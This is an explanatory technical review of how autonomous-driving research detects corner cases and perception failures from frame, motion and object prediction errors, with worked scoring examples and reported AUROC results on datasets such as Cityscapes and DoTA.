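# Detecting corner cases and perception failures in autonomous driving from prediction errors

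## Corner cases, perception failures and prediction errors

Corner-case detection from prediction errors finds unusual moments in driving without needing a description of them in advance. Engineers train a model on recordings of ordinary driving to forecast what a car's cameras or other sensors will record next. On a new drive, they compare each forecast with what the sensors actually record. A large difference marks the moment as unusual, and the car's software may be misperceiving the road.

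A corner case is a rare or unexpected driving situation that the system may handle badly. *An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors* (Ji, Chakraborty et al., 2025) gives the example of a 2023 collision in San Francisco. A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which rolled over her and stopped on top of her. California ordered Cruise to halt its driverless operations. A method that doesn't need a list of hazards written in advance is attractive because an engineer could easily leave such a sequence out.

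### What perception does

Perception is the part of a driving system that turns sensor data into objects, road areas and distances. The sensors are usually a mix of cameras, radar and LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. Fertig, Chandra Sekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings*, describe a common setup in which a detector finds objects in each frame and a tracker links those detections over time into an object list, with a position, speed and heading for every road user nearby. The planning software works from this list, so if a cyclist is missing from it, the car plans its path as though the road were empty there.

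Two perception tasks recur throughout the research. In object detection, a model draws a box around each object and names its class. Researchers compare each box with a hand-drawn one using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. They commonly count an object as found when the IoU reaches 0.5. In semantic segmentation, a model assigns every pixel of an image a class such as road, car or person. The usual accuracy measure is the mean IoU (mIoU) over all classes. The IoU for a class is the number of pixels that both the model and the correct labelling assign to it, divided by the number that either assigns to it. For example, if 100 pixels are truly road and the model marks 100 pixels as road, 80 of them correctly, the two sets together cover 120 pixels and the IoU for road is 80/120, or 67%.

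A perception failure is an output that is wrong in a way that matters for driving, such as a missed pedestrian, an obstacle that does not exist, or an object of the wrong class. *The missing link* (2021) defines a misperception more broadly, as any frame in which the output differs from the correct one, but notes that a missed vehicle may be hazardous close by and harmless far away. The danger also depends on the planned path. In an example from *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023), the same undetected car is a danger if the planned path runs into it and irrelevant if the path goes elsewhere. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) quotes an account of a fatal crash in which the software classified a pedestrian as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle,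 with changing predictions of the pedestrian's path. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also reports missed detections at several operators, but the incident reports do not adjust for how much each fleet drives and so give no failure rate.

### One street, several kinds of unusual

Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner (2022) use "anomaly" and "corner case" interchangeably in *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, as do others. But the terms have different meanings, which examples from a single street can show.

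Suppose a car whose models were trained in European cities is driving through an Australian suburb on a clear afternoon. A kangaroo is grazing behind a garden fence. Further along, the detector misses a pedestrian in ordinary clothes who is standing half behind a parked van, about to cross.

The kangaroo behind the fence is a novelty, which *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines as a sample that fits no category in the training data. It is also out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data on which the model was trained; *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses kangaroos as an example. And it is an anomaly, since it departs from what the model learned as normal, whether or not it is dangerous. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte and colleagues, 2019) gave the first formal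 definition of a corner case, which requires an unpredictable relevant object in a relevant location. The kangaroo does not meet that definition while it is behind the fence, but it does if it jumps into the lane. Even then, perception does not necessarily fail, because a detector that mistakes the kangaroo for a dog but locates it correctly still gives the car enough information to brake.

The pedestrian is the perception failure on this street, even though she is none of these things. People half hidden behind vans are common in any driving dataset.

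If fog rolls in, the images become out-of-distribution even though they contain nothing novel, since the objects look different but still belong to familiar classes. Yang and colleagues call this a covariate shift, and they call the change caused by a new kind of object a semantic shift.

### Levels, or distance from the training data

*Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) sorts corner cases into five levels, which run, at least in theory, from easiest to hardest to detect.

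| Level | What is unusual | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Part or all of the image is corrupted | Dead pixels; a leaf on the windscreen; glare at the end of a tunnel |
| Domain | The whole setting looks different | Heavy snow; a continental car's first drive in Britain |
| Object | An unfamiliar thing appears | A bear in a residential street; a pedestrian with a walking frame |
| Scene | Familiar things appear in an odd place or number | A fallen tree on the road; a demonstration; a traffic jam |
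| Scenario | A pattern unfolds over several frames | A person stepping out from behind a construction trailer; overtaking a cyclist; a first entry onto a freeway |

Heidecker and colleagues extended the scheme from cameras to other sensors, as *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) describes, and the benchmark *ExceptionDrive* (2026) still describes corner cases in much the same terms. The scenario level matters most for methods based on prediction. A person stepping into the road may look normal in any single frame, and the event is recognizable only from the sequence, so Breitenstein and colleagues recommend prediction chiefly for this level. They also suggest it for dead pixels, which stay in place while the rest of the image moves as predicted.

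The scenario level also mixes unfamiliarity with danger. Breitenstein and colleagues divide it into risky scenarios, which are familiar but could end in a collision (overtaking the cyclist); novel scenarios, which are unfamiliar but harmless (the freeway entry); and anomalous scenarios, which are both unfamiliar and dangerous. A score that measures only unfamiliarity should be high for the freeway entry but low for overtaking the cyclist.

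Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object to building definitions out of examples. Their strongest example is the traffic jam, which earlier work lists as an anomaly even though the automated systems that BMW and Daimler sell operate only in traffic jams. They propose to define corner cases by the training data instead. A sensor sample x with correct label y is a corner case if P(x, y) ≈ 0, where P is the distribution of the training data. In a semantic corner case, the training data lack the label, and the unfamiliar content is usually in one part of the image. In a covariate corner case, the labels are familiar but the image as a whole is not, as in fog. Pixel and domain levels fall under the covariate type, and object and scene levels fall under the semantic type.

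On this view, adding foggy images to the training set stops fog from being a corner case, and the same street can be a corner case for one company's car but not for another's. Prediction errors fit this definition well because they also depend on what the model was trained on. However, nobody can observe P directly, the definition gives no cut-off for "approximately zero", and rarity in a dataset does not measure danger. Schmidt and colleagues also judge samples one at a time and leave sequences to future work, so their scheme excludes much of the scenario level, where prediction could help most.

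### Normality models and their two kinds of error

A normality model is trained only, or almost only, on ordinary driving, and its errors serve as the anomaly signal. Ji and colleagues argue against instead training a detector on labelled examples of things going wrong, because every such example on the road is a potential accident. Collecting enough of them is therefore expensive and dangerous, and no collection would be complete. Breitenstein and colleagues add that a detector trained on particular corner cases may learn to find only those.

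Normality models produce either a reconstruction error or a prediction error. A reconstruction error is the difference between an input and the model's copy of it. The model, typically an autoencoder, compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Because it was trained only on ordinary scenes, it should rebuild those well and strange ones badly. A prediction error is the difference between what a model forecast for a moment and what the sensors then recorded. For example, the model of Ji and colleagues takes four camera frames and forecasts the fifth.

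A reconstruction model receives the frame it has to reproduce, so a flexible one may reproduce a strange object well. Some researchers add a memory of normal patterns to limit this. A prediction model has to generate the frame before it arrives, which makes it sensitive to abrupt changes, such as a swerve or a sudden impact, but less sensitive to a scene that is odd but changes slowly. Ji and colleagues use both reconstruction and prediction for this reason. A prediction error can be computed only once the frame has been recorded, so it always describes a moment that has just passed.

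To turn the difference between two images into a number, researchers commonly use the mean squared error (MSE), the average over all pixels of the squared difference in value. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale in decibels, where higher means that the two images are closer. With pixel values between 0 and 1, PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1/MSE):

- every pixel off by 0.1: MSE = 0.1² = 0.01, PSNR = 20 dB
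- every pixel off by 0.2: MSE = 0.2² = 0.04, PSNR ≈ 14 dB

Ji and colleagues reverse the sign of the PSNR so that a higher number means a more unusual frame. The result is a corner-case score, a single number computed from the prediction errors that measures how unusual a frame, region or clip is.

### Counting right and wrong alarms

An alarm flags every moment whose score exceeds a chosen threshold. Recall is the share of failures that it flags, the false alarm rate is the share of harmless moments that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged moments that are failures. If 10 of 1,000 moments are failures, and the alarm flags 8 of them along with 99 of the 990 harmless moments, recall is 80% and the false alarm rate is 10%, but precision is only 8 out of 107, or about 7%. Precision is low because the base rate of failures is only 1%, so even a modest false alarm rate produces far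 more false alarms than correct ones.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) evaluates a detector's score across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies, and the area beneath it equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless moment. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect ranking gives 100%. The AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so a detector with a high AUROC can still have poor precision. Papers differ on which class they count as positive. Yang and colleagues treat normal samples as positive, so a "false positive" in their survey is an anomaly that the detector missed.

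### From a bad prediction to a failure

The method treats a badly predicted scene as unusual, and an unusual scene as one where perception is likely to fail. But a model can predict an ordinary scene badly or an unusual one well, and perception can work in an unusual scene or fail in an ordinary one.

Ordinary driving scenes can be hard to predict. When a car turns sharply, most of the image shifts at once and new parts of the street come into view. Ji and colleagues note that methods built for fixed surveillance cameras struggle with rapid camera movement for this reason. They also give an example of an unusual event that is easy to predict: a car rolls into the one ahead so slowly that the model forecasts each frame accurately, and the collision goes undetected. Small objects pose a similar problem. If a pedestrian fills 1% of the image and the forecast is off by 0.5 on those pixels and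 perfect elsewhere, the MSE is 0.0025 and the PSNR is 26 dB, which is a better score than for a faint error of 0.1 across the whole frame.

The inference from an unusual scene to a perception failure is weaker still. Ji and colleagues describe a car painted in bright colours for a special event. A system that works on raw colour would probably flag it, but the driving is normal and a detector may box the car without trouble. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, measured failures in ordinary scenes. They ran a standard object detector on everyday photographs and counted an image as a failure if the detector missed even one person. Three novelty detectors, fitted only to images in which the object detector had found everyone, distinguished failures from successes with an AUROC of 52.5% to 54.3%, barely better than guessing. A model trained directly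 on labelled failures reached 92.9%. Part of that gap comes from the labels, which the novelty detectors never had, and none of the methods forecasts anything or works on driving video. Still, the result is consistent with the example of the missed pedestrian behind the van. On drawings, paintings, tattoos and bad-weather images, which really are unusual, two of the three novelty detectors improved to 66% and 69%.

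Results on fog better support the link between unusual images and perception failures. Schmidt and colleagues tested three densities of artificial fog on city street images. In the thinnest fog, their score separated foggy from clear images with an AUROC of 67.8%, and one segmentation model had an mIoU of 75.8%. In the thickest, the AUROC rose to 98.5% and the mIoU fell to 68.5%, so the fog that was easiest to detect also reduced segmentation accuracy the most. Three densities are weak evidence of a correlation, but unusualness is plausibly a fair guide to failure when the surroundings degrade the whole image, and a poor one when the difficulty is ordinary, such as a person partly out of view.

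How much the weak links matter depends on how the score is used. Offline, engineers run the score over stored recordings to pick out clips for training and testing, and a false alarm wastes a little of a reviewer's time. Online, the score runs in the moving car to detect possible perception failures, and a false alarm can make the car brake unnecessarily. Antonante and colleagues observe that even genuine perception failures are so frequent that a safety manoeuvre for each one would make the car impractical. Fertig and colleagues' monitor runs during the drive, in line with the monitoring that the safety standard ISO 21448 prescribes for cars already on public roads, but it only flags objects for later analysis and does not intervene in the driving.

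## Predicting the next camera frame and scoring the error

The most direct thing to predict from a car is the next image from its front camera. Researchers had already used next-frame prediction on surveillance footage, where the camera stays still. In 2019 Jan-Aike Bolte, Andreas Bär, Daniel Lipinski and Tim Fingscheidt, of the Technical University of Braunschweig and Volkswagen, adapted it to a moving car in *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving*, the paper that introduced the method. Its formulas are short enough to work through by hand.

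### An unpredictable object that matters

Bolte and colleagues define a corner case as a relevant object, in a relevant location, that a modern autonomous driving system cannot predict. An aircraft that suddenly appears at the top of the image is unpredictable, but it is not a corner case because it is irrelevant to the driving.

The third condition assumes that a driving system will handle any situation it can predict, however rare or critical. Bolte and colleagues accept that the condition excludes some events that others would call corner cases. The assumption is open to doubt, because a network can forecast an image without understanding it. For example, it may correctly forecast that a dark shape ahead will grow larger in the next frame while the rest of the car's software has not detected a stranded lorry.

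Three modules implement the definition. A segmentation network labels every pixel with one of 19 classes. Only the eight classes that can move count as relevant objects: person, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle. A prediction network forecasts the next frame from several consecutive frames. A detection module then combines the two outputs into a corner-case score between 0 and 1.

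For the location, the paper suggests that a real system would use LiDAR to measure the distance to each pixel and estimate the time to a collision. The paper itself uses a much simpler substitute, which assumes that objects higher in the image are further away.

### From pixel errors to a score

The score takes four steps, in which i stands for a pixel:

1. Subtract the recorded image from the forecast to get an error for each pixel: e(i) = forecast(i) − recorded(i).
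2. Set the error to zero wherever the segmentation label is not one of the eight movable classes.
3. Square the remaining errors, weight each by its row, and add them up: S = Σ e(i)² × (1 − h/(H − 1)). Here H is the number of rows in the image and h is the pixel's row, counted upwards from 0 at the bottom. The bottom row has a weight of 1 and the top row a weight of 0.
4. Rescale the sum to between 0 and 1: score = (S − min)/(max − min), where min and max are the lowest and highest sums in a set of comparison frames.

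Take an image with only five rows, so that H = 5, and three pixels with errors:

| Pixel | Row | Error | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1 | 40 | 0.75 | 1,600 × 0.75 = 1,200 |
| Car | 3 | 60 | 0.25 | 3,600 × 0.25 = 900 |
| Sky | 4 | 90 | none (not a movable class) | 0 |

The sum is 2,100. If the sums for earlier frames ranged from 500 to 4,500, the score is (2,100 − 500)/4,000 = 0.4. The pedestrian contributes more than the car despite her smaller error, because she is lower in the image and so presumably closer.

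The formula is looser than the definition in some respects. A distant object may still score high if its error is large enough to offset its low weight. The weight depends only on the row, so a pedestrian on the pavement gets the same weight as one in the lane at the same height in the image, even though the definition refers to the car's future path. And because the formula adds squared errors instead of averaging them, a street full of slightly mispredicted cars can outscore one badly mispredicted person. At equal weight, 100 pixels with an error of 10 contribute 10,000, while four pixels with an error of 40 contribute 6,400.

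To locate the prediction error within the image, an engineer can compute the sum separately for small patches, for example of 32 by 32 pixels. The paper's images measure 512 by 256 pixels, which gives 128 patch scores per image.

Because of the rescaling, each score depends on the comparison frames, and so does whether it crosses an alarm threshold. Offline, the comparison frames may be all the frames in the footage. The frame with the largest sum then scores 1 even if the whole drive was uneventful, which is fine if an engineer only wants to rank frames. Online, the comparison frames are either those of the drive so far or a separate validation set. A single extreme frame can then lower all later scores. If the earlier maximum had been 20,500 instead of 4,500, the frame in the example would score 0.08 instead of 0.4.

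Rescaling can also inflate a detector's test results. Ji and colleagues give an example with two five-frame videos, where the last three frames of each are anomalous. The raw scores are 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6 in the first video, and 1.2, 1.0, 1.6, 2.0 and 1.8 in the second. The anomalous frames of the first video score lower than the normal frames of the second, so the AUROC over all ten frames is 75%. Rescaling each video's scores by its own minimum and maximum raises the AUROC to 100%. Many papers rescale this way, but a car cannot do so while driving, because the highest score of a drive isn't known until the drive ends.

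### The monitored network determines which errors count

If the segmentation network labels the pedestrian in the worked example as road, step 2 sets her error to zero, the sum falls from 2,100 to 900, and the score falls from 0.4 to 0.1. The forecast is as wrong as before and the pedestrian is in the same place, but the perception failure has removed the error that could have revealed it.

Bolte and colleagues present the score as a way to give a perception module self-awareness and a measure of how critical the situation is. The design works against self-awareness when the monitored network misses an object, because the network's own output determines which errors enter the score. The score is better suited to warning of unexpected movement by correctly labeled objects than of perception failures.

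Unfamiliar objects raise the same difficulty. None of the 19 classes is an animal, so the network has to give a kangaroo in the lane some other label. The kangaroo's prediction errors count if that label is a movable class such as "person", but not if it is "vegetation". The paper notes that segmentation networks assign known classes to unknown objects, often with too much confidence, and proposes adding a separate anomaly detector for single frames. Lost cargo and traffic cones do not belong to any movable class either, so their prediction errors would not count, however large, unless the network mislabelled them as something movable.

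An engineer could use a second segmentation network only to produce the mask. This would help when the two networks make different mistakes, but networks trained on the same images may well miss the same pedestrian. Without the mask, the score would include the prediction error for that pedestrian, but also the errors for every tree and shop front.

### A demonstration on three videos

Bolte and colleagues tested their design on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes from 50 cities. Their segmentation network reached an mIoU of 78.4% on the dataset's evaluation images, close to the best results of the time. To predict the next frame, they compared PredNet, an existing video-prediction network that had already worked on footage from moving cars, with an autoencoder that they trained to output the next frame instead of a copy of its input.

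To get sharper images, they trained the autoencoder adversarially. A second network, the discriminator, learned to distinguish forecasts from real frames, while the autoencoder learned to produce forecasts that the discriminator would classify as real.

Cityscapes came with three demonstration videos. The authors trained each prediction network on two of them, tested it on the third, repeated this for every combination and averaged the results. They used greyscale images with brightness values from 0 to 255.

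| Network | MSE (lower is better) | PSNR (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PredNet | 319.19 | 23.41 dB | 0.795 |
| Adversarial autoencoder | 209.78 | 25.53 dB | 0.721 |

The square root of the MSE gives a typical error of about 18 brightness levels for PredNet and 14 for the autoencoder. PredNet scores better on the structural similarity index (SSIM), which equals 1 for identical images. Ollick (2024) explains in *Camera-based Anomaly Detection with Generative World Models* that SSIM compares spatial structure such as texture, while MSE compares pixels one by one and gives extra weight to large errors. Two distorted images can therefore have a similar MSE but look very different. Bolte and colleagues chose the autoencoder because it was simpler to modify and their score is built from squared errors.

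Errors were much higher in areas of fine detail, so the predicted and recorded frames were both blurred with a 10-by-10-pixel Gaussian filter before the comparison. The MSE then stayed near zero in many ordinary situations, with fewer and clearer peaks.

They marked three situations with medium to high scores in one of the videos:

- The car ahead turns right while the driver of the recording car steers slightly left to overtake it.
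- A pedestrian suddenly crosses the road in a bend. This produced the highest score.
- An oncoming car passes close by, and the network fails to predict it.

The pedestrian is a convincing example, but the oncoming car is less so. Oncoming traffic is an ordinary part of driving, and a network trained on only two short videos may not have learned how such cars move.

The authors had no labelled corner cases and knew of no dataset that could supply them, so they could not compute recall, a false alarm rate or an AUROC. Without independent labels, the demonstration is also partly circular, because the definition requires an object to be unpredictable and the high score is the evidence that it is. They also did not test what happens when segmentation fails. They chose the Cityscapes videos partly because their segmentation network had been trained on the same dataset and should work well there.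 Their stated next step was to stage, record and label corner cases.

### Why pixel errors mislead from a moving car

The car's own movement, or ego motion, shifts the whole image. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Traffic Accident Detection in First-Person Videos*, argue that this makes whole frames very hard to predict, and that most of the effort is wasted on houses and billboards that are unlikely to be involved in an accident. The mask in the Bolte system removes the houses but keeps parked cars, whose pixels also shift when the recording car turns. The prediction network receives only past frames and no steering data, so it cannot predict when a turn will begin. In the overtaking example, some of the error probably came from the recording car's move to the left.

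Ollick makes a related argument for world models, which predict how a scene will develop and can take the vehicle's own actions as input. The argument is that when the car is moving fast, its actions strongly affect what a normal next image looks like.

Fine texture causes large errors even when the forecast is almost right. If a fence's pixels alternate between brightness 0 and 200 and the forecast places it one pixel too far to the left, every pixel is wrong by 200. The same mistake on a plain wall produces no error. Blurring the forecast and the actual frame removes the fence's error by turning both versions into an even grey of about 100, but it also weakens errors on small objects, such as a distant child near the road. If the child is 2 pixels wide and 5 high, a plain 10-by-10 average shrinks an error of 100 to at most 10, and its square from 10,000 to at most 100.

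Forecasts also blur when several futures are possible. Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015), in *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*, attribute this to training networks to minimise squared error. Suppose a cyclist is waiting at a junction, and one pixel will have a brightness of 0 if he stays and 100 if he sets off, with equal probability. A forecast of 0 is perfect half the time and has a squared error of 10,000 the other half, or 5,000 on average. A forecast of 50 has a squared error of 2,500 either way. Training therefore pushes the network towards 50, which appears as a grey smear in the image.

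The smear is a problem for anomaly detection because both ordinary outcomes produce an error, while a brightness of 50, which never occurred in training, would produce none. Adversarial training should reduce the blur, since a discriminator can easily recognise an average of two futures as fake. But a sharp forecast still shows only one of them. If the network predicts that the cyclist will wait and he sets off, the squared error for that pixel is 10,000. This ordinary event then appears more unusual than it did with the blurred forecast, even though the predicted image looks better.

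Hazards that hardly change are at the other extreme. Mathieu and colleagues call predicting static areas trivial and measured accuracy only where the image was moving. Even in the moving areas of videos of human activities, repeating the previous frame gave a PSNR of 28.6 dB, better than the 27.6 dB of one of their networks trained on squared error. Bolte and colleagues did not compare their networks with this baseline, so it is hard to say how much of the networks' accuracy came from learning how traffic moves.

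A stationary obstacle grows smoothly in the image as the car approaches, so it is easy to forecast. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a car drives into two roadblocks, and the score of a frame-prediction network rises only after the impact. A half-hidden pedestrian standing behind a parked van is hard to detect for the same reason. Her pixels are easy to predict while she stands still, and if the segmentation network has missed her, the mask discards whatever error remains.

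### Results on labelled accidents

The 2019 system appears to have no published detection rate. Breitenstein and colleagues, from the same university and company, followed it with guidance on how to stage particular corner cases and which detection approaches suit them. Ollick noted in 2024 that recent camera-based anomaly detection for driving still rarely used prediction. The closest numbers come from research on dashcam accidents, where several groups tested a network called AnoPred. It was designed for surveillance cameras and, like the Bolte system, is trained adversarially to predict the next frame from previous ones. It scores the whole frame by its PSNR, without a class mask or a row weight.

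The first results were poor. In 2019 Yao and colleagues tested AnoPred on A3D, their collection of 1,500 accident clips from East Asia, and obtained an AUROC of 46.1%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Leaving out accidents that involved the recording car raised the score only to 50.7%. On a second dataset, from Taiwan, AnoPred scored 50.4%.

AnoPred scored higher in a larger test. In *When, Where, and What?*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2020) collected 4,677 accident videos from YouTube in a dataset called DoTA. Annotators marked when each accident became inevitable, when it ended, and which road users were involved. AnoPred was trained on the normal driving before each accident in the training videos and reached an AUROC of 67.5% on the test videos. One likely reason for the improvement is that the training and test footage came from the same collection, whereas the 2019 training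 data included many recordings of intersections around San Francisco.

The same study also checked whether the errors were in the right place. Its spatial measure, STAUC, works like the AUROC but weights each correctly flagged frame by the share of error in the high-error area that falls inside the annotated boxes. AnoPred scored only 24.4%. Its error maps often showed high error on trees and other background, so many of its correct alarms had little to do with the accident.

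The researchers then used an object detector to remove the background before prediction. Bolte and colleagues use a similar mask but apply it to the errors after prediction. The table gives the results, including averages by accident type. *A Memory-Augmented Multi-Task Collaborative Framework for Unsupervised Traffic Accident Detection* (2023) also lists both averages for accidents that involve the recording car.

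| Measure | Whole frame | Detected objects only |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all test videos | 67.5% | 64.8% |
| AUROC, recording car involved (average of 6 types) | 71.4% | 66.7% |
| AUROC, only others involved (average of 8 types) | 63.9% | 64.1% |
| AUROC, another vehicle hits an obstacle | 64.2% | 58.8% |
| STAUC, all test videos | 24.4% | 42.1% |

The mask made the errors far more relevant but the alarms slightly less accurate. Almost all of the lost accuracy came from accidents that involved the recording car. This may be because a collision jolts the camera and shifts the whole background, and the mask removes that useful evidence. Among accidents that involved only other road users, accuracy fell most when vehicles hit obstacles such as traffic cones and bumpers. Yao and colleagues observe that object detectors typically miss these obstacles, so the result is consistent with the concern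 that a mask hides objects the detector misses. However, this is only one accident type, and the study did not separate detected from undetected obstacles.

In 2025, Ji and colleagues repeated the whole-frame test on 1,490 DoTA videos without rescaling each video's scores and found an AUROC of 67.9%. The AUROC was 73.0% when the accident involved the recording car and 60.8% when it did not. They attribute much of this gap to distant accidents appearing small in the image.

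These figures show that whole-frame prediction errors carry a little information about accidents. They overstate how well the errors would work in everyday driving, because every DoTA video contains an accident. The labels also mark collisions and loss of control, not perception failures, so in many of the videos a detector may have detected every vehicle correctly right up to the crash.

Even with better generative models, prediction errors still occur in the wrong places. *UMAD* (2024) compares a world model's generated images with camera images and scores each object separately. On a benchmark with labelled anomalies, the object with the highest score was often not the anomalous one. Comparing images by features from a pre-trained network worked better than the other image comparisons, but fluctuations in the quality of the generated images sometimes spoiled the detection.

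## Predicting objects, motion and LiDAR points instead of whole images

Scenery and the car's own movement add so much error to whole-image prediction that several groups instead predict only the vehicles, only their movement, or only the shapes that a laser scanner measures. Alinezhad Noghre, Danesh Pazho and Tabkhi (2025) point out in *A Survey on Video Anomaly Detection via Deep Learning* that bounding boxes and motion fields depend on accurate preprocessing and can lose informative visual details.

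### Vehicles and their motion

Bogdoll, Imhof and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Video Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving*, took HF²-VAD, a method for fixed surveillance cameras, and adapted it to a moving car under the name HF²-VAD_AD. It looks only at vehicles and works in six steps:

1. An object detector draws a box around each vehicle.
2. A second network computes the optical flow, which gives the distance and direction that each pixel moved between two frames.
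3. The software cuts each vehicle out of several successive images and flow fields and resizes the cut-outs to 32 by 32 pixels.
4. An autoencoder reconstructs the flow in each cut-out. Memory modules at several of its layers store patterns from normal driving.
5. Another network predicts the vehicle's appearance in the next frame from its recent appearance and the reconstructed flow.
6. The software combines the flow error and the image error into a score.

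Step 5 uses the reconstructed flow, so a mistake in step 4 can also make the predicted image worse and widen the gap for unusual motion. But step 5 is not purely a forecast, because in the paper's notation its input includes the flow from the current frame to the next one, which can't be computed until the next frame exists.

The original surveillance method gives the whole frame the score of its worst box. Bogdoll and colleagues instead keep the boxes separate and score every pixel inside them. They scale each squared error x robustly:

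scaled error = (x − median) / (75th percentile − 25th percentile)

Suppose the reference errors are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The median is 4 and the percentiles are 3 and 5, so a new error of 10 scores (10 − 4)/2 = 3. If the largest reference error were 600, the new error would still score 3. The 2019 method of Bolte and colleagues divides by the full range, so a single error that large would have made all the other scores nearly equal. The software then averages the scaled errors over the colour channels, adds the flow and image parts with chosen weights, and places the result at the vehicle's position in the full image. Pixels outside the boxes score 0, which gives a dense anomaly map showing which vehicle is behaving oddly.

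The training data came from the driving simulator CARLA and covered 38 scenarios in four cities, with more than 30,000 frames of normal traffic. The test used 13 scenarios from AnoVox, a benchmark of simulated anomalies. In each one, the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, and harder than any vehicle in the training data. The table gives the AUROC per frame and the FPR95, which is the false alarm rate per pixel at the threshold that catches 95% of the anomalous pixels.

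| Setting | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes from the detector | 67.0% | 2.6% |
| Correct boxes supplied | 79.1% | 2.8% |
| Correct boxes, flow error only | 79.1% | 2.8% |
| Correct boxes, image error only | 69.2% | 96.7% |
| Correct boxes, highway in rain | 91.7% | 99.3% |

AUROC falls by 12 points when the detector's own boxes replace the correct ones. The low FPR95 in the first row reflects only part of that loss, because the paper measures it only where detected and true boxes overlap, which leaves out vehicles that the detector missed altogether. The result in the last row follows from how FPR95 is calculated. If more than 5% of the anomalous pixels have a score of 0, catching 95% of them requires a threshold of 0, which flags the entire image.

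In the comparison of flow and image errors, the best setting ignored the predicted image altogether, which is awkward for a method built around prediction. Bogdoll and colleagues kept a small weight on the image only because the difference was negligible. However, the flow autoencoder alone reached an AUROC of only 67.5% in a separate test, and they do not reconcile the two results. Sudden braking may also favour flow, since it changes a vehicle's motion much more than its appearance.

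The paper shows three kinds of failure. Vehicles that turn in front of the car often get high scores, probably because the training data contain few of them. In heavy rain, the detector sometimes misses the vehicle ahead, and without a box the method can't compute a score or raise an alarm. In another scene, the box covers only part of the vehicle ahead and the detector misses a truck entirely. Because the method relies on the detector's boxes, it still depends on the perception it monitors, which also weakened the 2019 mask.

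### Scenes, pairs and single vehicles

Xen, a 2025 ensemble by Ji and colleagues, covers more kinds of anomalies by running three models side by side. Each model, called an "expert" in the paper, learns a different aspect of normal driving.

The scene expert has two parts. The first uses the last four frames to estimate how the scene is moving, predicts the next image from that motion, and scores the error. The second reconstructs the predicted motion together with a depth map of the scene. Leaving colour out of the second part keeps an oddly painted car from raising the score. It also seems to help generally, since the second part alone reached an AUROC of 64.1% on dashcam accidents, compared with 58.7% for an older autoencoder of similar design that reconstructs colour images.

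The interaction expert takes the boxes of two road users over three frames, compresses their joint movement into four numbers and rebuilds it. If two cars close in on each other without slowing down, their joint movement should be hard to rebuild, even if each car follows a smooth path. To limit computation, the expert considers at most the 20 closest pairs.

The behaviour expert predicts where each object's box will be over the next ten frames, or one second. It measures how much its predictions for the same frame vary, rather than how far they are from the actual box. By the time a frame arrives, the model has made up to ten predictions for it, each from a different earlier frame. The score is their standard deviation divided by the height of the box. If predictions of a car's position have a standard deviation of 6 pixels, a distant car 30 pixels high scores 0.2 and a nearby one 300 pixels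 high scores 0.02. Without this division, the expert's AUROC falls from 68.4% to 66.7%. Ten identical predictions score 0 even if they are all wrong.

To combine the experts, Ji and colleagues first express each score as a number of standard deviations above its average in normal driving. They then smooth the scores over time with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity through noisy measurements. At each frame, the filter moves its running estimate of each score part of the way towards the latest reading. With the paper's noise settings, this step settles at about 27% of the gap. A reading that jumps from 0 to 10 for a single frame raises its estimate to 2.7, while one that stays at 10 for five frames (half a second) raises it to 7.9. This suppresses flicker but adds some delay. The final score weights the four estimates equally (the scene expert supplies two), so an anomaly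 that raises only one of them is diluted to a quarter of its strength.

The test used DoTA, the dashcam accident dataset from the previous section, with 3,275 videos for training and 1,490 for testing. For comparison, the table includes the whole-frame predictor AnoPred and an earlier method by Yao and colleagues that predicts only object boxes.

| Method | AUROC, all videos | Recording car involved | Only others involved |
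|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-frame prediction | 67.9% | 73.0% | 60.8% |
| Box prediction | 65.0% | 64.8% | 65.6% |
| Scene expert | 69.1% | 74.4% | 62.0% |
| Scene and interaction experts | 72.5% | 76.0% | 67.7% |
| All three experts | 74.4% | 77.3% | 70.6% |

The two object-based experts help most in accidents that involve only other road users, where whole-frame prediction is weakest. Box prediction alone fails when there is no object to draw a box around. When the recording car leaves the road, box prediction has an AUROC of 44.1%, worse than guessing, compared with 74.1% for the full ensemble. The ensemble's lowest AUROC, 60.2%, is for other vehicles hitting obstacles. In these videos, the obstacle is often hidden and the tracker often loses the vehicle after the impact.

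Starting the Kalman filter at the first frame of each video, before all the experts have enough frames to produce a score, raises the overall AUROC to 75.1%. Part of this gain comes from how the DoTA videos were cut, because they usually begin with normal driving, which matches the filter's initial assumption.

Ego motion still affects box predictions, since a sharp turn shifts every box in the image. Yao and colleagues' method takes the car's own movement as an input. Ji and colleagues left it out because estimating it requires camera details that are missing for much internet footage, and the estimate often fails on featureless roads. They report that aggressive lane changes and fast driving in complex urban areas produce scores that look just like those of an accident.

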